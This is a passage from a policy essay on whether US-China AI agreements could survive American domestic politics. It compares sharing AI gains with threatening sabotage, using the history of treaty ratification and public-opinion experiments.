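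Kreps and colleagues moved the argument from voters to Congress. In their model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *n*. A politician values the result at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*)

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about the competition and is high for hawks.

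Suppose a treaty would cut both countries' spending from 16 percent to 8. A senator with a *g* of 1 gains 8 points (hundredths of value) if the rival complies, because the country saves money and the military balance stays the same. She loses almost 9 points if the rival cheats and stays at 16 percent. She should vote for the treaty only if she thinks the rival is more than 52 percent likely to comply.

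Now suppose she puts that chance at 40 percent and knows that the president has better intelligence. If the president's *g* is also 1, he would not have signed unless he expected the rival to comply, so his signature persuades her. If his *g* is only 0.36, he would gain 2 points from cutting spending even if the rival cheated, so she learns nothing from his signature and votes no.

A dovish president can still win the ratification vote with the endorsement of a senator who has seen the intelligence and is hawkish enough for others to trust. The president usually has to give something in return, normally more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession a ratification premium.

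An endorsement the president gets by offering something in return can still be credible, because other senators can learn from how much she had to offer. For example, an expert senator might share her views but belong to the other party, and count a defeat for her as worth 10 points. Endorsing a treaty with a rival who will comply would leave him 2 points worse off, because he would gain 8 from the treaty but give up the 10. Endorsing one with a rival who will cheat would leave him about 19 points worse off. If his colleagues see him accept an offer worth only 2 or 3 points, they can conclude that the treaty is safe.

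### What arms-control treaties cost

In June 1979 Carter signed SALT II, which would have limited Soviet and American long-range missiles and bombers. He had already cancelled a new bomber and talked of eliminating nuclear weapons, and Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter therefore needed the endorsement of Sam Nunn, who later helped create the programme to dismantle Soviet weapons.

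In return for supporting the treaty, Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December, which still didn't satisfy Nunn. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

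Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who wrote a history of the SALT II debate, believes the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in August 1979. If he is right, the delay caused by bargaining over the terms of ratification helped prevent it. The treaty still had some effect, since both countries said they would respect its main limits, and Reagan did so until 1986.

Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admit American inspectors. These terms and Reagan's reputation made the treaty easy to defend, although one conservative group ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain. Reagan did not have to promise new weapons to win the Senate's support. But Democrats held up the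 vote until the two governments had settled a dispute about inspections, and they added a condition that no president could later reinterpret the treaty without the Senate's agreement. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988.

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans supported it. Clinton had offered a payment here too, about $4.5 billion a year for a programme to keep old warheads reliable without testing them. But he had no hawkish expert to vouch for the treaty. Nunn had retired, and Nunn's Republican partner, Richard Lugar, opposed it, as did six former defence secretaries. When defeat looked certain, 62 senators asked their leaders to postpone the vote, but a few opponents refused. For at least another quarter of a century, the United States continued its own halt to testing, which had begun in 1992.

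Two arms treaties with Russia suggest how much the president's identity matters. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 cut deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 a side and contained no new inspections. John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but the Senate approved it unanimously. Obama's New START of 2010 set the limit at 1,550, though it counted bombers more generously, and included inspections.

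Obama nonetheless had to promise $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, and he raised this to about $85 billion after the Republicans' gains in that year's midterm elections. Most of the bargaining was with Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times, but he turned them down in November. They won support instead from Bob Corker of Tennessee and several secretaries of state from earlier Republican administrations. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

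Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 had also made senators more suspicious, so Obama's reputation does not explain the whole difference. Kreps and colleagues compare only two pairs of treaties, and every treaty's circumstances differ. But the pattern fits their argument that doves can get arms-control agreements ratified if they offer senators more in return.

New START expired in February 2026, but the nuclear modernisation has continued. A side payment can outlast the agreement it was meant to secure.

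AI could make this kind of bargain harder. Russia did not object when Obama promised to modernise the American arsenal. Hawks might demand more spending on military AI in return for supporting a pause on the largest models, but computing power bought for a permitted military use could also train a forbidden model. China might then refuse the deal, or demand a larger share of the gains for staying in it.

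### Sharing the seabed

None of those treaties gave the rival money or technology. The best-known attempt to make the United States share both is the Law of the Sea Convention, which it has still not joined.

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed be the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies were becoming interested in the potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that cover parts of it. Only a few rich countries could hope to develop the machinery to mine them. The others wanted a claim on the proceeds before anyone knew how large these would be, and countries without advanced AI might want the same now.

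American governments were at first willing to discuss sharing the gains from seabed mining. Nixon proposed in 1970 that royalties from the seabed should help poor countries. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered to help finance an international mining company and supply it with technology.

The 1982 convention created that company, called the Enterprise, and an International Seabed Authority to control all mining beyond national limits. A private firm that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of equal estimated value and let the Authority reserve one for the Enterprise or a developing country. Under one payment option, the firm would owe 5 percent of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12 percent afterwards. A mine producing $400 million of metal a year would pay $20 million a year at first and $48 million later. If the Enterprise could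 not buy suitable equipment on the open market, the firm had to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms.

Reagan accepted most of the convention, which also covers shipping, fishing and coastal waters, but not the part on mining. He objected to the compulsory sale of technology and to limits on how much firms could produce. The United States had no guaranteed place on the Authority's council, and other countries could eventually have changed the mining rules without the Senate's consent. He also complained that some of the money might go to national liberation movements, which Americans took to include the Palestine Liberation Organization. In April 1982 the conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with the United States against, and Reagan refused to sign it.

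By the early 1990s nobody had started commercial mining, and other rich countries were also staying out of the treaty. Negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to meet most of Reagan's objections. They removed the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and required the Enterprise to start mining through joint ventures. They also guaranteed the United States a permanent seat on the council if it joined. Clinton signed the revision and sent it to the Senate that October.

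A month later the Republicans won the Senate. Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings. Under later chairmen, the committee approved the convention by 19 to 0 in 2004 and 17 to 4 in 2007, but it never reached the floor, even though George W. Bush, the Navy, the oil industry and the US Chamber of Commerce all urged ratification. Kerry tried again in 2012, but 34 Republican senators had said by July that they would vote no, exactly enough to defeat it.

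One of their complaints was about the sharing that remained. A country that extracts oil or gas from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore has to pay part of the value to the Authority, which distributes it to other members. The payments start at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and rise by a point a year to 7 percent. For a field producing $1 billion a year, the country would pay nothing for five years, $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. Critics called this a tax paid to foreigners and warned that dictatorships would receive some of it.

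Many of the senators who opposed sharing under the Law of the Sea also opposed treaties that shared nothing, so their opposition doesn't show that the Senate will never share. In December 2012 they blocked a convention on the rights of disabled people because they feared that it would let foreigners interfere in American law. The vote was 61 to 38 in favor, short of the two-thirds required. The United States also loses little by staying out of the Law of the Sea, since it already has most of the navigation rights by custom, but if senators refused a deal with China, it would lose China's restraint.

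It is discouraging that the 1994 concessions did not get the Law of the Sea Convention ratified. They won over the mining and oil companies, a Republican president and most of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but 34 senators could still block it. A hawk's support may not be enough either, since George W. Bush was about as hawkish as any recent president and could not get a vote in the full Senate.

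### Nuclear fuel for communist countries

The Senate once approved a plan to share a dangerous technology with other countries, including communist states. In December 1953 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and research. Negotiators finished the statute of this agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1956. Eisenhower promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and said the United States would match what all other countries gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms.

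The Soviet Union would have a seat on the agency's board, and its allies, such as Poland and Czechoslovakia, could join and apply for help. John Bricker, a Republican from Ohio, led the opposition when the Statute came before the Senate in 1957. He and other critics feared that American uranium would end up in communist countries.

They had some reason to worry. Under the text, a government that had made uranium available had to deliver it to whichever member the agency specified, and the United States had one of 23 votes on the board and no veto. The administration's case relied mainly on the inspections. Countries that received material would have to keep records and admit the agency's inspectors, who could report any diversion to the United Nations. Other governments would soon be selling reactors too, so supporters could argue that it was better to set common rules first.

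The Senate approved the Statute on 18 June 1957 by 67 votes to 19, nine more than it needed. It added a condition that the United States would leave if the members amended the Statute in a way the Senate rejected. That August, Congress passed a separate law requiring its approval for any uranium beyond what Eisenhower had promised. In effect, sceptics gained control over future contributions of uranium, whereas Nunn and Kyl would later ask for weapons.

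Bricker's fears came true only in a small way. Most governments preferred to buy uranium directly from each other, so the agency supplied little. Some American fuel went through it to research reactors in Yugoslavia and Romania, communist states that kept their distance from Moscow. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that scientists at the institute with the American-fuelled reactor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

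Several things could explain why the Statute succeeded where the Law of the Sea failed. Eisenhower was a Republican and a victorious general. The United States chose how much uranium to give, whereas the seabed rules obliged American firms to pay. Senators in 1957 were also more willing to defer to a president on foreign policy. And Congress could cap the uranium at 5,000 kilograms. That cap has no obvious equivalent for a trained AI model, because its new owner can copy it indefinitely.

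The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the same bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return gained a right to receive help with civilian nuclear power. The Senate approved it 83 to 15.

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use this treaty as a model for AI. They argue that sharing technology can sometimes prevent a race when cash cannot. If a leader pays a laggard to stay out, the leader eventually gets too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses. If the leader shares some of its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has to keep its word.

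This is a strong argument for sharing technology, but it would be hard to sell to the Senate. The arrangement is believable to China because China would remain able to compete, but a senator who opposes selling chips would see that as the reason to vote no.

### Polarisation and China's side of the table

Most of the large majorities for arms control date from a less partisan Congress. In Kreps and colleagues' model, polarisation has the same effect as making the opposition more hawkish. In the earlier example, the expert senator valued a defeat for the president at 10 points and would endorse a safe treaty in return for a concession worth 2. If he valued the defeat at 15, he would require a concession worth 7. Democratic presidents have to concede more, and have more reason to use executive agreements instead of treaties.

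In the new Senate, a Democratic president's treaty would get roughly 70 votes if every Democrat and a third of Republicans supported it, about the share of Republicans who voted for New START. If only 7 percent of Republicans supported it, as with the test ban, it would get 59 votes and fail. New START was the last major arms-control treaty the Senate approved, so nobody knows which level of Republican support is now more realistic.

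The Senate voted more recently on an agreement that benefits China in September 2022, when it approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down certain refrigerant gases, by 69 to 27. The amendment is part of a treaty system in which rich countries pay into a fund that has given money to China. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made the replacement gases, and 21 Republicans voted for it. But senators first voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and to demand that it no longer be treated as one under the treaty, a status that makes it eligible for money from the fund.

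Trump's position as a Republican might help him get an AI treaty ratified, because a hawk's concession is persuasive when he seems reluctant to make it. But he may have lost some of that advantage by defending the sale of AI chips to China against members of his own party for more than a year. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on arms control, and that lobbying can inform legislators and reduce the president's advantage in knowledge. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake, which gives them reason to lobby, and some of them probably understand the technology better than the White House does.

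China's leader would have to want the deal too. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An unelected leader has less need to persuade voters, so he can act on his own wish for peace, and foreign governments like dealing with him because he seems eager. In both of Goldfien's cases, an elected hawk negotiated with an unelected dove: Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

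By this argument, the best prospects for an AI agreement would come from a known hawk in Washington and a leader in Beijing who wanted to slow down. But the two doves were not safe just because they did not answer to voters. Egyptian soldiers who belonged to an Islamist group assassinated Sadat in 1981, two and a half years after he made peace with Israel, and hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. A Chinese leader would not need 67 Senate votes, but he would have to judge, with no vote count to go by, how much the army and the party would tolerate.

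## Which arrangement lasts longer, and what happens when the two are combined

A president can quickly threaten to sabotage China's AI projects, but paying China to limit them requires a law and possibly a treaty. The table applies the three tests of political sustainability to both arrangements and shows how each arrangement would fail.

| | Sharing AI gains | Threatening sabotage |
|---|---|---|
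| **Adoption** | Needs a law to spend money, and perhaps 67 senators | The president can act alone |
| **Survival** | Congress votes on the money every year, and a new president can stop asking for it | Continues unless a new president drops it |
| **Execution under cost** | A visible cost every year, hardest to defend in a recession or a quarrel with China | Almost no cost until China crosses the line, then an attack or a public retreat |
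| **How it fails** | China misses a payment and knows within months | Nobody may know until China calls the bluff |

The benefit of sharing is mostly that it prevents disasters, and voters seldom reward prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after natural disasters but not for spending to prepare for them. A payment to China would be even less popular than other spending on preparation.

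### Ten years of each

Suppose, for illustration, that Congress votes every year on payments to rival states, and each vote has a 90 percent chance of passing. The chance that the payments last ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If each vote has a 98 percent chance of passing, the chance rises to about 82 percent.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that China tests an American sabotage threat by starting a forbidden project. The chance that it does so at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the president is as likely to back down as to attack, there is about a 20 percent chance of an attack on China during the decade and about a 20 percent chance of a public retreat. When payments stop, by contrast, the two countries go back to racing and can still negotiate.

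Sharing AI gains and threatening sabotage could cost the same on average but feel very different to voters. Ten annual payments of $10 billion add up to $100 billion. If an attack and its aftermath cost the United States $500 billion, a 20 percent chance of one over the same decade also costs $100 billion on average. But voters would see a payment every year, and there would be an 80 percent chance that they saw no attack that decade.

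This arithmetic treats each year's vote as independent of the others. One problem is that nobody knows the true odds at the start. Congress might be friendly, passing the payment 98 percent of the time, or hostile, passing it 82 percent of the time. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 90 percent, but the chance of lasting ten years rises from 35 to 48 percent, because a friendly Congress would probably keep paying throughout. After five successful votes, the chance that Congress is friendly has risen from 50 to 71 percent, so China would have reason to trust an old programme more than a new one.

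The danger is also likely to be concentrated around changes of president. If the payment has a 98 percent chance of surviving an ordinary year but only a 60 percent chance when the other party takes over the White House, its chance of lasting a decade with two such handovers is 31 percent. A treaty would remove only some of this risk. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses are pervasive in international agreements.

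A constant 5 percent annual chance that China tests the threat is probably too high now and too low later, since China has more reason to cross the line as superintelligence comes closer. If the annual chance starts at 1 percent and doubles each year, the cumulative chance of a test is 28 percent after five years and 82 percent after seven. The two arrangements could also fail together, which would make each a poor backup for the other. For example, a crisis over Taiwan might lead Congress to stop the payments in the same month that it led China to defy the threat.

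The arrangements may not need to last ten years. If the dangerous part of the race took three, payments with a 90 percent chance of continuing each year would have a 73 percent chance of lasting throughout, and a sabotage threat with a 5 percent chance of being tested each year would have only a 14 percent chance of being tested at all. But those three years would probably be the hardest for both arrangements, so the yearly odds could be worse than these.

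### What voters do when a leader breaks an agreement

China would have more reason to rely on a promise of payments if American voters punished presidents for breaking agreements. Voters do seem to punish this, but less than they punish empty threats.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compared public reactions to an empty threat and a broken promise to stay out of a conflict. In the study, 2,226 Americans read a story about one country invading another. When the president threatened to intervene but did nothing, 29 percent approved, compared with 51 percent when he had said he would stay out and did. When he promised to stay out but sent troops, 41 percent approved, compared with 53 percent when he had threatened force and used it. The empty threat therefore reduced approval by 22 percentage points, and the broken promise reduced it by 12.

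In other versions, the president had received new information and military experts agreed with his change of course. The penalty for breaking the promise then nearly disappeared, and 51 percent approved. Dropping the threat won 65 percent approval, which was now more than never having made it. A president could use the same excuse to stop paying China.

The promise in that experiment offered nothing to a foreign country, so it is closer to a pledge not to attack than to a pledge to pay. Chaudoin (2014) tested a broken trade agreement. Learning that their leader had broken it affected only people with no opinion on trade, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little. In YouGov's poll on sharing AI research with China, 36 percent were unsure. If a broken AI agreement lowered the president's approval by 15 points among a group of that size and did not change it among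 anyone else, overall approval would fall by about 5 points.

Climate agreements are a closer match for yearly payments, because keeping the promise raises people's bills. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. Only 17 percent approved if the government then did nothing, and 73 percent if it made the full cut. But 64 percent approved of a 5 percent cut, a fifth of what the government had promised.

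By that logic, a president could pay China a fraction of what he owed and lose little support. Foreign criticism would make this harder. When other countries said the United States should be ashamed, approval of the 5 percent cut fell to 42 percent, and criticism from allies had no more effect than criticism from other countries. An apology restored most of the lost approval. But underpaying China might draw even less disapproval than the emissions shortfall did, because many respondents presumably wanted lower emissions anyway, and far fewer Americans want to pay China.

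Joining an agreement can create some of the support it needs. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports that Americans were much more willing to support emissions controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. Leaving can reduce that support, at least among the leader's followers. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes a survey of Americans taken just before Donald Trump's second inauguration and again after he announced withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 points lower the second time. Other events in those weeks could have contributed, but support also fell among people who had only read that withdrawal was likely.

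Supporting withdrawal from an international organisation can win a candidate votes. In four survey experiments during Trump's first term, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024, *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*) found that candidates who wanted to leave a flawed organisation gained support from Republicans and lost it from Democrats. Describing the exit as good for American interests made it more popular, mainly among independents. Many respondents still preferred to stay.

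Opinion on arms control with a rival also splits by party. The Open Skies Treaty let the United States, Russia and other members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. In an experiment in *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 74.5 percent of Democrats opposed leaving the treaty, while 67.7 percent of Republicans supported leaving.

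A new president is therefore a greater danger to either arrangement than a sitting president who changes his mind. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the same president made the promise and broke it. A successor who campaigned against payments to China would be keeping his word by ending them, as Trump was when he left the nuclear deal with Iran. A successor could also disown a threat, but has less reason to while it costs nothing.

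Other countries may penalize a government for leaving a treaty even when voters do not. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that the remaining members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that government over the next seven years, a loss that few voters would notice.

### Paying a rival while threatening it

Hendrycks and colleagues expect their sabotage stand-off to lead eventually to negotiated sharing, and in principle each scheme could make up for the other's weakness. In the opening example, a state with a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 still raced when offered a share worth 25 with only a 60 percent chance of arriving. Suppose it also faces a 40 percent chance of sabotage. The threat alone would not stop it, because racing would still be worth 18 and cost 10. Adding the offer raises the cost to 25, because a state that races also gives up a share with an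 expected value of 15, so it stays out.

This assumes that the threat does not affect the payments. Legislators who have heard the president call China's AI programme worth bombing may be less willing to send China money. If the threat cuts the chance that the payments arrive to 30 percent, the expected loss from racing is only 17.5, and the state races despite both the threat and the sharing programme.

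How voters see the combination depends on who makes the threat. If China threatened American data centres and the United States then agreed to pay, opponents would call the payment protection money, with some justification, because it would reward the threat and give China a reason to make another.

If the United States both threatened China and paid it, the president could tell voters that China agreed to limits out of fear. That would be easier to defend than payment alone, and the threat might give a dovish president some of the credibility that hawks have when they make concessions. But the threat would make the deal harder for China's leader to defend at home. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that an American military threat made Chinese respondents disapprove more of backing down, and adding money might make their leader look bribed as well as bullied.

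It might help to make the agreement first and use the threat to enforce it. American voters could understand a warning against expelling inspectors or restarting a closed data centre, and it would leave much less room for argument about whether China had crossed the line than a warning against "fully automated AI research". China's leader would also find it easier to accept a penalty for breaking an agreement he had signed than an ultimatum from Washington.

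### The missile trade Kennedy hid

John F. Kennedy combined a public threat with a secret concession. On 22 October 1962 he told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, announced a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy. According to the History News Network, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first suggested privately that he would withdraw his missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiters from Turkey.

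That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Under their arrangement, as the Wilson Center describes it, the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba in return for a US promise not to invade and the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months". Moscow had to keep the Turkish part of the deal secret. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal on 28 October.

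Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* uses declassified minutes to show that, from the early days of the crisis, Kennedy and some of his advisers were more flexible in private than memoirists or critics acknowledged. Kennedy admitted none of this publicly. Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, he telephoned three former presidents and misled them, telling Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal". He also refused Khrushchev's attempt to put the trade in writing.

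Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy to consider a missile trade. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official as saying "Adlai wanted a Munich", an accusation of appeasement that referred to the 1938 agreement giving Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Both writers were friends of the president, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). Letters published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, indicate that Kennedy secretly arranged the attack himself, although he had just made the deal Stevenson recommended.

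Kennedy's officials hid the connection between the removal of the Jupiters and the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. As the Jupiters came down, the State Department warned its embassies in Turkey and Italy about "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal, according to a National Security Archive publication. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, also from the National Security Archive, recounts that former aides kept the secret for more than 25 years. They did not fully acknowledge that the agreement had been official until 1989, after Dobrynin disclosed the details.

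Kennedy evidently thought that a trade would hurt him at home. Midterm elections were nine days away when Khrushchev gave in, and Kennedy's approval rating rose above 70 percent afterwards. But he also kept the trade secret because Turkey and other allies would have resented an open bargain over their defence. Since voters never heard about the trade, nobody knows whether they would have punished him for it. They did hear about his promise not to invade Cuba, which seems to have done him little harm.

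Khrushchev suffered much of the political damage from the secrecy, because he seemed to the world to have retreated for very little. When his colleagues removed him two years later, Cuba was among their complaints. A Chinese leader considering a similar deal would have to ask whether he could stay in power if he looked like the loser while the concession that made the deal worthwhile remained secret.

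A president could not hide $10 billion a year in the same way. The Jupiters were obsolete, Kennedy could remove them without asking Congress for money, and the trade was over within six months. A small, quick concession might still stay secret, such as a promise to leave a particular Chinese network alone or to delay a military AI system. A ten-year promise would be harder to sustain in secret, because every new president would have to learn about it and agree to keep it.

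The secrecy may also have made later compromises harder. For a generation, Americans believed that the Soviet Union backed down because Kennedy stood firm. Politicians who wanted to trade concessions with a rival could not cite Kennedy's most famous success as an example.

### Which designs might hold up

Payment in kind did well in the Russian weapons programmes, where it gave American contractors a reason to defend the spending. For AI, medicines would probably offend voters least. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests narrow AI systems for uses such as health care, and defensive technology such as better protection against biological weapons or cyberattacks. But a government that was also threatening sabotage could weaken its own threat by sharing cyber defences. In the earlier example, if the defences cut the chance of successful sabotage from 40 to 20 percent, the value of racing would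 rise from 18 to 24, just below its cost of 25.

A commercial purchase avoids the yearly vote, as the uranium deal did. China is unlikely to sell its chips, but it could sell safety research or access for inspectors. Neither has an obvious market price, and critics would say Washington was disguising a payment as a purchase.

Congress would need fewer votes if it put the money in escrow, where a third party would hold it until China met its obligations. Suppose a yearly programme has a 60 percent chance of passing the first time and a 90 percent chance at each of nine renewals, which gives it a 23 percent chance of paying out in full. If Congress instead put ten years of payments into escrow at once, China would be more likely to get all the money even if that larger bill had only a 40 percent chance of passing. But opponents could campaign against "$100 billion for Beijing" instead of $10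 billion.

Escrow also depends on whoever holds the money. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, where Iran could use it for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel the next month, Washington and Qatar reportedly agreed to stop Iran from using the money. China would want a holder that the United States could not pressure like this, and Congress would be reluctant to accept one.

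*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes using escrow as a penalty too. Each country would deposit something valuable and lose it if it broke the agreement. The paper also recommends small, reversible steps. China might stop its largest projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart them if the United States stopped paying. This would limit China's losses if Congress voted to end the payments, but American critics would complain that China still had everything it had promised to give up.

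These devices may stop working late in the race. According to the same essay, a country with very advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with few consequences. If China expected this, it would have little reason to count on payments due after that point, however well Congress had protected them. China would therefore value early payments much more than late ones.

A fund with many contributors would spare the president from paying Beijing directly, and other rich countries would share the cost. But Americans divide by party over multilateral institutions, so the fund might gain Democratic votes and lose Republican ones. A Republican successor could also easily leave it. Since returning to office, Trump has withdrawn the United States from dozens of international organisations and agreements, according to Good Authority.

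Paying Americans a dividend first might delay any payment to China by years. No experiment has tested whether voters who had received a dividend would then agree to share with China.

Private warnings fit better with sharing than public threats do. They spare China's leader a public retreat, and they don't encourage Congress to think of China as a military target just before it votes on the money. They are also easier for a president to abandon. The most promising combination may therefore be a private warning before an agreement and a public one after it, aimed only at clear violations.

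### Restraint without payment or threats

Domestic politics could also change how attractive it is for the United States and China to leave each other alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models their competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. Including the cumulative risk of disasters such as misuse or loss of control in the model could make cooperation possible.

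Root models two countries as the players, rather than politicians who answer to other people. This matters because voters can change a leader's incentives. In a simple version of the game, each country gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage therefore always earns a country one more point than cooperation. If voters would take away 2 of a leader's points for the risks of sabotage, the leader does better to cooperate whatever the rival does. If they would instead take away 2 points for not sabotaging, the leader's incentive to sabotage grows from one point to three.

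*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how fast each country develops AI that can replace people at most tasks. The country that builds it first receives one payoff and the other country receives another. Sharing would raise the losing country's payoff and sabotage would lower the winner's, so either could make racing less attractive. But the model leaves out domestic politics. It assumes that governments control the pace of development and both see the same benefits and risks.

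In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr argues for mutual restraint. He thinks the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to justify an attack. He expects it to develop through many small steps and advance faster in some fields than in others, so neither country gains a complete advantage at any one moment. In the meantime, he worries more about terrorists using AI and systems escaping control.

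His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting its data centres, strengthening its power grid and cyber defences, and training people to cope with disruption. An attacker should then expect retaliation, much as it would have in the Cold War.

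Mazarr does not discuss voters or legislators, but much of his plan would suit them. The money would stay in the United States, contractors in many districts would earn some of it, AI companies would not have to slow down, and critics could not call the plan a gift to China. Its main political weakness is that voters tend not to reward preparation for disasters, so Congress might neglect the plan until after the first disaster.

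The promise not to attack would be easier to make than to rely on. It resembles the promise to stay out of a war in Levy and colleagues' experiment, which a president could break with almost no penalty by citing new intelligence. Mazarr accepts that promises not to attack would not remove the distrust between the two countries, but sees them as a base for further measures.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. That spares a president the fights over payments and threats, but leaves both countries free to keep racing. If Mazarr is wrong and one country makes a sudden leap, better-protected data centres would make the leader harder to stop.
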